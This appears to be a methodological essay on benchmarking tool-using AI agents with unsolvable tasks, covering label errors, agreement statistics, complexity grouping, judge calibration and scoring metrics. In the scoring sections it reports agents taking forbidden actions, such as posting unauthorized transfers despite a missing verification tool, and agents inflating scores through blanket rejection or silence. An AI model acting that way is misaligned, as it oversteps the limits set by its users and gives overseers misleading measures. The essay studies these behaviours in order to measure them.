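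The annotators gave the same answer on 95.8% of the tasks and settled the other 12 by discussion. In the end they confirmed 268 of the 283 labels, or 94.7%, and the rate was between 93% and 96% in every collection. Of the 15 wrong labels, 8 were wrong because an equivalent tool was still available and 2 because the user's message already contained the information. The annotators gave no clear reason for the other 5.

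The annotators knew that every task was supposed to be unsolvable, which may have made them more willing to agree with that label. Mixing in unlabelled tasks with all their tools intact would have shown whether the annotators could tell them from the unsolvable ones.

#### Why the agreement statistics differ

The raw agreement of 95.8% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the tasks were unsolvable. Two people who almost always answered "unsolvable" would agree most of the time without reading the tasks. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report two statistics that adjust for chance agreement, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1. For the same answers, kappa is 0.66 and AC1 is 0.95.

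The published figures imply roughly these counts, if the disagreements split evenly:

| | Annotator B: unsolvable | Annotator B: solvable |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: unsolvable** | 258 | 6 |
| **Annotator A: solvable** | 6 | 13 |

Both statistics have the form (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ only in the formula for pₑ.

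For kappa, pₑ is the agreement expected between two people who guess at random but give each answer as often as the annotators did. Each annotator answered "unsolvable" for 264 of the 283 tasks, or 93.3%. Two such guessers would agree with probability 0.933² + 0.067² = 0.875. Kappa is therefore (0.958 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875) = 0.66.

For AC1, pₑ is 2 × 0.933 × 0.067 = 0.125, which gives (0.958 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.95. With two answers, this pₑ is highest, at 0.5, when they are equally common, and falls toward zero as one becomes dominant. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet argued that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable. An AC1 of 0.95 therefore can't be called "almost perfect"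 just because a kappa of 0.95 often is.

The counts are more useful to a benchmark designer than either statistic. Of the 25 tasks that at least one annotator thought were solvable, both thought so for only 13. The annotators were much less consistent at spotting wrong labels than you would expect from the raw agreement.

In AgentAbstain's first round of ratings, AC1 was 0.92 but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.045, because the three annotators hardly ever flagged the same pair. Between them they flagged 11 pairs, and the reported totals imply that only one of these had more than one vote against it. In the second round, at least two annotators flagged each of the three suspect pairs, and kappa was 0.87. Liu and colleagues attribute the low kappa in the first round to the shortage of flawed pairs, but flawed pairs were also rare in the second round,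 so their rarity alone doesn't explain the low kappa.

### Ambiguous tasks

Some tasks have more than one correct label. For the African railway request described earlier, Krechetova and Kochedykov accept a rejection, either of two kinds of map, or statistics based on a threshold for "significant" networks. They do this because practitioners often ask ambiguous questions that an analyst could reasonably approach in different ways.

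Accepting several answers avoids penalizing a sensible agent for choosing differently from the designer. But it also makes the task less informative, since a program that rejects every task gets it right. It is also hard to reconcile with GeoBenchX's rule that the agent should infer missing details. Read strictly, that rule means the agent should pick a threshold and continue.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) instead requires the agent to abstain and point out the ambiguity if a request leaves out something needed to justify a particular result. An agent that chose a threshold for "significant" and stated it clearly would pass on GeoBenchX but fail under this scheme.

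Either rule can work if the agent's instructions match it. If the designer wants to accept both an attempt and a rejection, the task should go in a third category that counts toward neither the solve rate nor the rejection rate. Otherwise an agent can raise its solve rate by rejecting tasks. Ambiguity also makes review harder. Liu and colleagues found that annotators agreed slightly less on pairs with ambiguous actions than on those with missing tools.

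### Correct answers without the needed tools

In GeoBenchX, the reference solution can also be an empty list of calls, for questions that a model can answer from general knowledge. Such knowledge is a problem for unsolvable tasks, because a model may know an answer that its tools can no longer provide.

Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 apparently successful FeasiGen runs and found that in 91 of them the agent answered without calling any required tool. They suspect the models had memorized the answers. If so, scores on the original tasks may also overstate how well the models use tools.

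Memorization is a plausible but unproven explanation for a model answering directly. The model may also be able to do the tool's job itself, find the answer in the user's message, or make something up. The published counts of correct answers do not show which of these happened. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, supposedly completed 104 of the 107 unsolvable tasks from τ-bench, although it had solved only 19% of the original tasks with every tool available. Keren and colleagues explain that τ-bench marks a task by comparing the final state of a database with a target. If a task requires changing the database, a model cannot complete it just by remembering an answer.

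A designer could test for memorization by changing the stored data so that the correct answer changes. If a model without the tool still gives the old answer, it probably memorized that answer. If it gives the new answer, the information must be available some other way, so the task is solvable without the tool.

The label also depends on whether answers from memory count. A user who wants a country's capital may not care whether the model looked it up, but an analyst who needs this month's figures does. When the instructions forbid answers from memory, as FeasiGen's do, "unsolvable" means the agent cannot obtain the answer with the tools provided, even if the model already knows it.

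### What wrong labels do to a score

In FeasiGen's checked sample, 5.3% of the tasks labeled unsolvable were actually solvable. If a benchmark had the same error rate, an agent that is always right would solve those tasks and reject the rest. Each solution would count as a failure to reject, so the agent's rejection rate would be 94.7%, while a program that rejected every task would score 100%.

More generally, let e be the share of wrong labels, r the agent's rejection rate on the truly unsolvable tasks and f its rejection rate on the mislabeled ones. Then:

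observed rejection rate = (1 − e)r + ef

The observed rate is too low by e(r − f), and adding tasks does not reduce this error if the share of wrong labels stays the same. With 1,036 tasks, the perfect agent's score of 94.7% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 10,000 tasks, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points, but the score would still be 5.3 points too low.

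Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores. Suppose 5.3% of the tasks labelled unsolvable can in fact be solved. A careful agent rejects 95% of the truly unsolvable tasks and 2% of the mislabelled ones, while an overcautious agent rejects 92% and 60%, respectively. If every rejection counts as correct, the careful agent scores 90.1% and the overcautious one 90.3%.

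A designer who has a good estimate of e can bound the true rate without knowing f. With e at 5%, an agent with an observed rejection rate of 80% has a true rate between about 79%, if it rejected all the mislabeled tasks, and 84%, if it rejected none of them.

Wrong labels among the solvable tasks similarly lower the solve rate, and both kinds of error lower accuracy on matched pairs. If 5.3% of the unsolvable versions and 2% of the solvable versions had wrong labels, and the errors were independent, an agent that was always right would have a paired accuracy of about 93%.

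Checking a sample of tasks shows how common wrong labels are, but corrects only those in the sample. If the 753 unchecked FeasiGen tasks have the same error rate as the sample, about 40 of them also have the wrong label. It is best to review every task. If that costs too much, reviewers can start with the tasks that several strong agents tried to complete instead of rejecting, since wrong labels are likely to be more common there. The agents should come from different developers, because if reviewers looked only at one model's apparent failures, every correction would raise that model's score.

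## How to group tasks by complexity

Benchmark designers often sort tasks into groups of increasing complexity and report a score for each group. A user who needs only simple maps can then check the score for that group, and developers can see where an agent starts to fail. If a benchmark includes unsolvable tasks, though, the group scores are comparable only when each group has about the same share of unsolvable tasks. In GeoBenchX, that share ranges from 17% to 76% across groups.

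### GeoBenchX's four groups

Krechetova and Kochedykov sorted their tasks mainly by the operations they require. In the simplest group, merge-visualize, the agent joins a table of statistics to a map layer and colors the map by value. One task is "Map the relationship between GDP per capita and electric power consumption per capita globally". Besides choosing the right data, the agent needs only two tool calls, or three for a map of two indicators. Krechetova and Kochedykov included fewer of these tasks because the tasks vary so little.

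In the process-merge-visualize group, the agent must also filter the data or do calculations on columns before it draws the map. For example, the task "Compare rural population percentages in Western Asian countries" requires the agent to identify which countries are in Western Asia.

The spatial operations group includes the Bangladesh railway question. In this group, the agent combines different types of data in one task, and the answer may be a number instead of a map.

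The last group covers heatmaps and contour lines, with tasks such as "Create a heatmap of earthquake occurrences in regions with high population growth". The agent has to work out whether the heatmap and contour tools can complete the task, and then choose values for many settings. Krechetova and Kochedykov call this group the most challenging.

| Group | Tasks | Solvable | Unsolvable | Unsolvable share |
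|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge-visualize | 36 | 30 | 6 | 17% |
| Process-merge-visualize | 56 | 28 | 28 | 50% |
| Spatial operations | 53 | 30 | 23 | 43% |
| Heatmaps and contour lines | 54 | 13 | 41 | 76% |
| Sum of the groups | 199 | 101 | 98 | 49% |

The groups add up to 199 tasks, although the benchmark has 202. The unsolvable tasks add up to the reported 98, so the three missing tasks are probably solvable. Krechetova and Kochedykov's README for the public repository gives no counts, so it does not show which group they belong to. They would change any group's unsolvable share by at most 4 percentage points.

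The uneven shares do not seem to have been deliberate. Krechetova and Kochedykov write that 41 tasks in the last group "ended up being unsolvable" with the available data and tools.

### What the group scores mix together

Krechetova and Kochedykov report only one match rate per group, which combines solvable and unsolvable tasks. The last row of this table shows what a program would score by rejecting everything:

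| Model | Merge-visualize | Process-merge-visualize | Spatial operations | Heatmaps and contour lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 66% | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 72% | 60% | 40% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 33% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 65% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 39% | 26% | 53% |
| o3-mini | 36% | 46% | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 68% | 53% | 30% | 32% |
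| Rejects everything | 17% | 50% | 43% | 76% |

(Sonnet 3.5's published shares of full, partial and failed matches in the first group add up to 104%, so its 72% may be a few points too high.)

In the hardest group, the program that rejects everything beats the best model, o3-mini, by 15 points. The program also narrowly beats every model on spatial operations.

The changing mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks is enough to explain why o3-mini appears to get better in the table as the tasks get harder. If its overall rates of 21% on solvable tasks and 76% on unsolvable ones had applied in every group, its four scores would have been about 30%, 49%, 45% and 63%, close to its actual scores. Because complexity and solvability vary together (they are confounded), a difference between group scores could come from either.

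The results still put bounds on the solve rate for solvable tasks. In the easiest group, Sonnet 3.7 matched a reference solution on about 24 of 36 tasks. At most 6 of those matches were on unsolvable tasks, so it solved at least 18 of the 30 solvable ones, or 60%. In the hardest group it matched only about 3 tasks, so it solved at most 3 of the 13 solvable ones, or 23%. The solvable heatmap and contour tasks were therefore harder for Sonnet 3.7 than the solvable tasks in the easiest group. For o3-mini, the same calculation allows any solve rate from 0% to 100% in the hardest group.

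Gemini 2.0 scored 43% on solvable tasks and 46% on unsolvable ones overall, so differences in the mix of the two alone would have left its score at around 44% in every group. Instead, its score fell from 68% in the first group to 32% in the last. The later groups were harder for Gemini, but the scores do not show whether it became worse at solving tasks, at rejecting unsolvable ones, or at both.

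The confounding also distorts the figures on wasted steps. Krechetova and Kochedykov compare the length of each agent's solution with the reference solution, which for an unsolvable task is a single `reject_task` call. An agent that makes six other calls before rejecting the task therefore exceeds the reference by 600%. Sonnet 3.7's average excess was 91% in the easiest group and 605% in the hardest, but only 39% across all the solvable tasks. Much of the increase between groups is probably due to the larger share of unsolvable tasks in the harder groups.

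An uneven mix also creates a surface clue, since about three-quarters of the tasks in the heatmap and contour group are unsolvable.

### Balancing the groups

A designer can avoid the confounding by giving every group the same share of unsolvable tasks. With 200 tasks and four groups, for example, each group could have 25 solvable and 25 unsolvable tasks. If the tasks come in matched pairs, putting both versions of a task in the same group produces this balance.

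The designer should still report the solve rate and the rejection rate separately for each group. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the solvable tasks and rejects 40% of the unsolvable ones in an easy group, but solves 40% and rejects 80% in a hard group. Its combined score is 60% in both groups, even though it behaves very differently in them.

Reporting solve and rejection rates separately would also help with an existing benchmark whose groups are unbalanced. The average of a group's two rates estimates what the agent would score if half the group's tasks were unsolvable. In GeoBenchX, the easiest group's rejection rate would depend on only 6 unsolvable tasks and the hardest group's solve rate on only 13 solvable ones, so the estimates for both groups would be very uncertain.

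Leaving out unsolvable tasks also removes the confounding, but then the benchmark cannot measure whether agents reject such tasks. *GISAgentBench* (2026) takes this approach, with 349 mapping and spatial-analysis tasks that its developers verified as solvable with the tools provided.

### Ways to define complexity

GeoBenchX's groups reflect the type of operation, which is only loosely related to the amount of work a task takes. About 75% of the solvable tasks have reference solutions with four to six tool calls, and the rest have up to 14. A designer who wants to know how agents handle longer tasks could group tasks by solution length instead.

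*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks built from successful runs on 121 tool servers. A model passed a task only if it succeeded in all three attempts. Average accuracy was 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more. The scoring may account for part of this decline. The automatic scorer checks whether a run produced each required effect. Human reviewers rated 461 results that the scorer had failed and would have passed 230 of them. Tasks with longer chains probably have more effects to check, and so more chances to be failed wrongly.

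"Length" can also mean different things. In one of Kamiński and colleagues' tasks, the user wants to compare the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The recorded solution has 11 calls, none of which depends on the result of another. If each call needed the previous result, an early mistake would affect every call after it. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) counts the distinct types of tool a task requires, so repeated calls to the same tool do not make a task more complex.

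Keren and colleagues distinguish structural difficulty from interaction difficulty. Structural difficulty depends on the solution, including its length and how many of its calls change records instead of just reading them. Interaction difficulty comes from vague instructions, misleading records and uncooperative users, and counting tool calls does not measure it.

Task complexity and interaction difficulty both affect scores a lot. When Keren and colleagues split their tasks in half by length, scores were 30% lower on average for the longer half. When they split them by the number of calls that change records, scores were 43% lower for the half with more of these calls. The two effects may overlap, since longer tasks may also contain more changes. The effect of interaction difficulty is easier to isolate, because they had a language model make existing tasks more confusing while keeping the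 correct sequence of tools. This lowered success rates by 36–55% when Gemini 3 Pro rewrote the tasks and by 16–37% when GPT-5.2 did.

Raising interaction difficulty can change whether a task is solvable, so designers who include unsolvable tasks need to do it carefully. For example, Keren and colleagues add decoys such as a fully booked flight on the user's route. If another suitable flight has seats, the booked one is only a distraction, but if none does, the task is unsolvable. Vaguer instructions can also make it unclear whether a task should be labeled solvable.

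#### Controlling complexity with parameters

In an artificial task, the designer can set the complexity directly. In *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents fill gaps in a grid, such as a weekly course schedule. Each gap has 25 candidates, and only one is correct. Some wrong candidates break a rule for that gap, such as a maximum course price. Others, called decoys, satisfy the gap's rules but break a rule for the whole schedule, such as a limit on the total price. Adding gaps makes the task longer, and adding decoys makes the agent reason more about the schedule as a whole.

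Yang and colleagues create 324 tasks by combining six numbers of gaps with nine decoy budgets in each of six subject areas. Every number of gaps occurs with every decoy budget, so the effects of gaps and decoys can be distinguished. In separate tests, adding gaps increased the number of steps agents took, and adding decoys to schedules with 15 gaps lowered their scores.

A designer could add solvability to this scheme as a third factor. Each schedule has exactly one solution, so deleting the correct candidate from one gap would make the task unsolvable. The numbers of gaps and decoys would not change, and each complexity level would have equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

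Setting several difficulty parameters is less useful if they all rise together. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rates 934 web-browsing tasks on seven kinds of difficulty, including navigation depth, visual complexity and amount of reasoning. Average accuracy was 73.9% at the lowest overall level, 54.8% at the middle one and 28.1% at the highest. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that tasks at a higher overall level tend to be harder in several ways at once, so a low score on visually complex pages could be partly due to the harder reasoning those tasks also require.

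#### Separate categories for different kinds of complexity

Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, use Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. They divide 50 scenarios equally among five categories and ran OpenAI's o3 once on each scenario:

| Category | What it adds | o3's success rate |
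|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing beyond the standard rules | 80% |
| Non-constructive actions | Some blocks must move out of the way before going to their final place | 70% |
| Impossible | No sequence of moves reaches the goal | 100% |
| Additional constraints | A block cannot rest on a smaller one | 70% |
| Partial observability | The agent sees only the top two blocks of each stack | 60% |

With ten scenarios per category, each scenario is worth 10 points, so the differences among the four solvable categories are weak evidence. The impossible scenarios are not divided by complexity. They use several sets of rules but have only one combined score, so a reader cannot tell whether o3's ability to recognize them depends on the rules. o3 also wrongly declared some solvable scenarios impossible, so its perfect score on the impossible ones may partly reflect a tendency to give up. *GeoNatureAgent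 (GNA)* (2026), an environmental mapping benchmark that borrows `reject_task` from GeoBenchX, also puts its deliberately unsolvable tasks in a separate category.

Jobs and colleagues could instead have made half the scenarios in each of the other four categories impossible. To do that, a designer has to decide what makes an impossible task as complex as a solvable one.

### The complexity of an unsolvable task

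In a matched pair, the designer can assign the unsolvable task the same length as its solvable version, because an unsolvable task has no solution to measure. The Bangladesh question needs about seven calls: load the railways, load the country borders, select Bangladesh, find the railways inside it, draw the buffer, locate the population grid and add up the people. If the designer changes the tools or data to make it unsolvable, that version also counts as a seven-call task. When an unsolvable task has no solvable version, a reviewer can estimate how many calls it would take if the missing data or tool existed.

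The twin's length indicates how much work the user is asking for, but it says little about how hard the obstacle is to notice. For that, the designer can count the calls an agent would make before it had enough information to recognize the obstacle. For the Bangladesh question, in the order above, the counts would be:

| Change that makes the task unsolvable | Calls in the solvable twin | Calls before the obstacle is visible |
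|---|---|---|
| Remove the buffer tool | 7 | 0 |
| Remove the railway layer from the catalog | 7 | 0 |
| Delete the Bangladeshi lines from the railway layer | 7 | 4 |
| Delete the population figures for Bangladesh | 7 | 7 |

The agent can see the first two obstacles at once because it starts with a list of tools and data set titles. To count the calls needed to reveal each of the others, the designer can run the twin's reference solution on the altered data and have a reviewer read each response. The count depends on the order of the calls, since an agent that checked the population grid first would discover the missing figures sooner.

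An agent can also see the evidence but misunderstand it. When the search for railways inside Bangladesh returns nothing, the agent has to realize that the layer is incomplete. Otherwise it might report that nobody in Bangladesh lives near a railway.

Some obstacles require reasoning more than exploration. In Blocksworld, an agent can usually see the rules and the position of every block after two tool calls. On the impossible scenarios, o3 took in less than a third as much text as on the basic ones but generated almost five times as much. This suggests it recognized most of the impossible ones by thinking through possible moves, with relatively few tool calls.

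It makes sense to group tasks by the length of the solvable twin, so that both versions of a task stay together, and to record separately how many calls each unsolvable task takes before the obstacle is visible. This number helps to interpret early rejections. On GeoBenchX's unsolvable tasks, o3-mini averaged about 1.2 calls, including the rejection itself, compared with about 7.5 for Sonnet 3.7, so o3-mini must usually have rejected tasks without loading any data. That is reasonable when the list of tools or data sets already shows the problem, but not when the problem is a gap inside a file.

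## How to score runs as match or no match

Each run produces a transcript of the model's messages, tool calls and tool results. To compute a success rate, a benchmark has to reduce each transcript to a 1 or a 0. The scoring rule determines, for instance, whether an agent gets credit for stopping without saying anything, or for saying it won't make a payment that it has already sent.

### One run, step by step

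Suppose an agent answers the Bangladesh railway question with these seven calls, in simplified form:

```
load_geodata("railways")
load_geodata("country borders")
filter_categorical(borders, country="Bangladesh")
select_features_by_spatial_relationship(railways, bangladesh)
create_buffer(bangladesh_railways, 1000)
get_raster_path("population")
get_values_from_raster_with_geometries(population, buffer)
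```

Krechetova and Kochedykov write out the calls and their arguments as a snippet of Python code. A language model judge compares the snippet with one or more reference solutions in the same format. The judge's prompt describes every tool and includes scored examples. The judge explains its reasoning and gives a score of 2 for a match with any reference, 1 for a partial match or 0 for no match. A score of 2 counts as 1 in the match rate.

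The two snippets don't have to be identical. An agent could load the borders before the railways, or reach the same result in another way. The judge uses comments in the reference solution to determine which differences matter.

This procedure scores the agent's tool calls and ignores its final reply, so an agent that makes all seven calls and then misreports the population still gets a match. GeoBenchX's outputs mix maps, tables, numbers and text, and Krechetova and Kochedykov judged it impractical to write out the correct output for every task. When the answer is a single number, a designer could compare that number as well.

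### Ways to register a rejection

A dedicated tool such as `reject_task` leaves a record that a simple program can find. But an agent may decline in words without calling the tool. If it made no other calls, its solution is an empty list, which doesn't match the reference solution of a single `reject_task` call. The designer also has to decide how to score an agent that calls `reject_task` and then draws a map, which is possible because the tool only returns a message. Ending the run at the first `reject_task` call would prevent this.

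In FeasiGen, Cheng and colleagues instruct the agent to assess the task before starting and, if a required tool is missing, to reply only with "STOP" and a brief description of what is missing. The scorer looks for this stop signal in the final response and also accepts equivalent phrases such as "the required tool is not available".

The prompt asks the agent to decide before acting, but the scorer does not check when the agent decided. An agent could change a customer's booking, discover that it can't finish and then write "STOP", and the run would count as a correct rejection. An agent that calls no tools can still fail if it doesn't explicitly refuse. When Llama 3.1 405B called no tools, it explicitly refused in only 63–76% of runs, compared with 80–88% for the smaller 70B version. In the other runs, the 405B model tended to offer partial answers or conditional suggestions, which count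 as continuing.

#### Checking both the reply and the actions

AgentAbstain scores runs using the agent's tool calls and its final reply. Liu and colleagues divide tools into those that look things up, those that verify something and those that change the environment, such as `send_email`. If a task requires a change, they list the state-changing calls in its planned solution as critical actions. To pass the version it should decline, an agent must make none of these calls, and a judge shown only the final reply must find that the agent declined or asked for clarification. If a task requires only information, the score depends only on the judge's verdict on the reply.

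Across 17 models, the runs on tasks to decline had these outcomes:

| | The reply declines | The reply does not decline |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent withholds the action** | 59.9% (correct) | 17.8% |
| **The agent takes the action** | 2.6% | 19.7% |

Scoring only the replies would pass about 62% of these runs, and scoring only the actions would pass about 78%. Reply-only scoring would give credit to agents that act and then decline. For example, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but posted unauthorized $500 transfers anyway. Agents acted and then declined in 115 runs, and the combined rule failed 98 of them. The other 17 passed because they were on information tasks, where only the reply counts.

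Checking the log of calls, rather than the final state of the environment, catches attempts that fail. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money. The balance didn't change, so comparing it before and after would have missed the attempts.

The check looks only for the listed tools, so an agent that does the same damage with another tool can pass. It also compares only tool names, so an agent that emails the wrong address can still pass on the solvable version. Liu and colleagues' "act accuracy" therefore measures whether the agent went ahead, a lower standard than solving the task.

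The three benchmarks also differ in their prompts. GeoBenchX and FeasiGen explain how to reject a task, while AgentAbstain's prompts are meant to favor neither attempting a task nor rejecting it. Since an instruction to stop changed GPT-4's behavior so much on WebArena, rejection rates from prompts with and without such an instruction are not comparable.

#### Runs without a decision

Liu and colleagues leave out of the calculation any run that ends because the agent reaches the limit on rounds or returns an empty message, along with technical errors. This excluded only 83 of nearly 9,000 runs, 77 of them because the agent ran out of rounds, and counting them as failures barely changed the ranking.

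It is generally safer to count runs that are cut off or end in an empty reply as failures. An agent that keeps trying an impossible task until the program cuts it off has not recognized the problem. Leaving out empty replies would also let an agent raise its score by staying silent on tasks it finds hard. If a run fails because of a fault in the provider's service, the designer can repeat it instead.

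### What the judges add to the score

#### Partial matches

Krechetova and Kochedykov report partial matches separately and count only full matches in the match rate. Partial matches make up at most 3% of any model's results on unsolvable tasks, so this choice hardly matters there, but they make up 10–23% on solvable tasks. Counting them as successes would raise Claude Sonnet 3.7's solve rate from 50% to 73%. It would also put Claude Haiku 3.5, which is one point behind GPT-4o on full matches, ahead by 66% to 59%.

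Counting partial matches as failures is a sensible default, since a user who asks for a map of one thing and gets a map of something similar may not notice. It also produces the yes-or-no scores that the usual sample-size formula assumes. However, an agent that gets one argument wrong then scores the same as an agent that did nothing useful, so it helps to publish the partial matches too.

#### Several judges

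GeoBenchX uses three judges (Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) and averages their match rates, so a run that only one judge accepts counts as a third of a match. A designer who wants a single 0 or 1 for each run could take a majority vote instead, but this can change the overall match rate. For example, if there are three runs and each judge accepts a different one, averaging gives a match rate of 33% and majority voting gives 0%.

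Krechetova and Kochedykov scored solutions to 44 tasks by hand to test the judges. Sonnet 3.5 gave the same score as the human on 40 tasks (91%), GPT-4o on 38 (86%) and Gemini 2.0 on 36 (82%). With so few tasks, Sonnet 3.5's long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The true rates for all three may also be lower than these results, because they used the same 44 tasks to tune the judging procedure.

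AgentAbstain's judge, GPT-5.4, has an easier job because it only decides whether a reply declines the task. It disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 4 of 200 replies, each time labeling the reply a refusal when the majority did not. It disagreed with annotators from outside the author team on 2 of 80 further replies. But the judge's prompt reveals whether the agent was supposed to act or decline, which could bias the judge toward the expected verdict.

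A judge might also favor models from its own developer. All three GeoBenchX judges were among the seven models under test. Liu and colleagues checked for such favoritism by rescoring three models' replies with judges from two other developers. GPT-5.5's paired accuracy was 52.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as judge and 51.2% and 55.2% with the other two judges, so there was no sign that GPT-5.4 favored it.

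### Correcting for judge error

An agreement rate is not enough to correct a score, because wrongly accepting a failed run and wrongly failing a good one push the score in opposite directions. The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. The judge's acceptances consist of correctly accepted matches and wrongly accepted failures:

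observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 50% of runs and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected match rate is (0.50 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.80 = 43.75%. In a set of 1,600 runs, that means 700 true matches and 900 failures. The judge accepts 665 of the matches and 135 of the failures, for a total of 800, or 50% of the runs.

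The same judge overrates any agent whose true rate is below 75% and underrates any agent whose true rate is above it. It also shrinks the gap between two agents' rates to 80% of its true size, if the judge's error rates are the same for both.

GeoBenchX's published agreement rates can't be used in this formula because they don't separate wrong acceptances from wrong failures. Suppose the 44 hand-scored runs were half matches and half failures. An observed match rate of 50% would correct to 39% if Sonnet 3.5's four disagreements were all wrong acceptances, and to 61% if they were all wrong failures.

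#### Valid margins of error

The formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers have used it since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval that covers two sources of chance, the choice of test runs and the limited number of hand-scored runs used to estimate the judge's accuracy. For a large sample, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately:

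[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n judged runs. The sensitivity q₁ is estimated from m₁ hand-scored matches, and the specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ hand-scored failures. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples.

In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

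The correction has a price, though. In the example above, with 200 judged runs and the hand-scored runs split evenly between matches and failures, the margins would be roughly as follows:

| Hand-scored runs | Margin with the corrected judge | Margin from the hand scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | ±14.5 points | ±14.7 points |
| 200 | ±10.2 points | ±6.9 points |

With 44 hand-scored runs, the judge adds almost nothing. Anyone willing to score 200 runs by hand would do better to score the agent's 200 runs directly than to use the judge. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that, even if it could score unlimited runs, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both to beat hand scoring with the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

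#### Sharing one calibration across agents

The correction would save much more labor if one set of hand-scored runs could be used for every agent on the benchmark. This works if the judge makes the same errors for every agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly it can fail when the errors differ between agents.

Fiedler's main diagnostic is Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on whether the answer is right. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the other estimates.

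In one test, Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate calibrations gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

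PPI++ did better. It starts from the success rate among an agent's own hand-scored runs and adjusts it by comparing the judge's acceptance rate on those runs with its rate on the rest. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval still missed the true difference.

Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each model, and checking whether J differs between models before sharing a calibration. A shared calibration can mislead even when this check finds no difference. On math questions, the two models' J values were compatible with being equal, but a shared calibration produced a clear 8.9-point gap between the models when the true gap was 0.3 points.

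The designer should also estimate judge error separately for solvable and unsolvable tasks, because recognizing a rejection is much easier than deciding whether two solutions of seven tool calls each are equivalent. If agents reject tasks with a dedicated tool, a program can score the unsolvable tasks without a judge, leaving more human time for the solvable ones.

### The metrics and what trivial agents score

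A benchmark can combine the scores of individual runs in several ways. A useful test of a metric is how it scores an agent that ignores the content of the task. The last three columns of the table below show the scores for an agent that always rejects, one that always attempts, and one that tosses a fair coin to decide. The table assumes that every attempt at a solvable task succeeds, which gives the last two agents their best possible scores.

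| Metric | Formula | Always rejects | Always attempts | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | Matched solvable tasks / all solvable tasks | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Rejection rate | Correctly rejected unsolvable tasks / all unsolvable tasks | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| False continue rate | 1 − rejection rate | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Pooled match rate, with GeoBenchX's mix | All matched tasks / all tasks | 48.5% | 51.5% | 50% |
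| Balanced accuracy | (Solve rate + rejection rate) / 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Paired accuracy | Pairs with both versions right / all pairs | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The pooled match rate depends on the mix of tasks, so an agent that rejects every task scores higher than six of the seven models on GeoBenchX. Its score may be slightly higher than the 98/202 in the table, because either a rejection or a solution counts as a match on some ambiguous tasks.

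Cheng and colleagues' pooled score has the same weakness. Their τ-bench set has 107 unsolvable tasks and 165 original ones, so an agent that always stopped would score 39.3%, higher than the 37.1% scored by the best of their nine single-agent models.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the ratio of solvable to unsolvable tasks, but an agent that rejects every task still scores 50%. That is hard to beat because an agent gets credit for a solvable task only if it attempts the task and gets it right. An agent that rejects 70% of unsolvable tasks and solves 25% of solvable ones scores only 47.5%.

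#### Why random acting cannot exceed 25%

Suppose an agent attempts every task with probability a, regardless of the task's content. To get a matched pair right, it must attempt the solvable version and reject the unsolvable one. If the two decisions are independent, the probability of doing both is a(1 − a), which equals 1/4 − (a − 1/2)². This probability peaks at 25% when a is 1/2, and failed attempts at the solvable version can only lower the agent's score.

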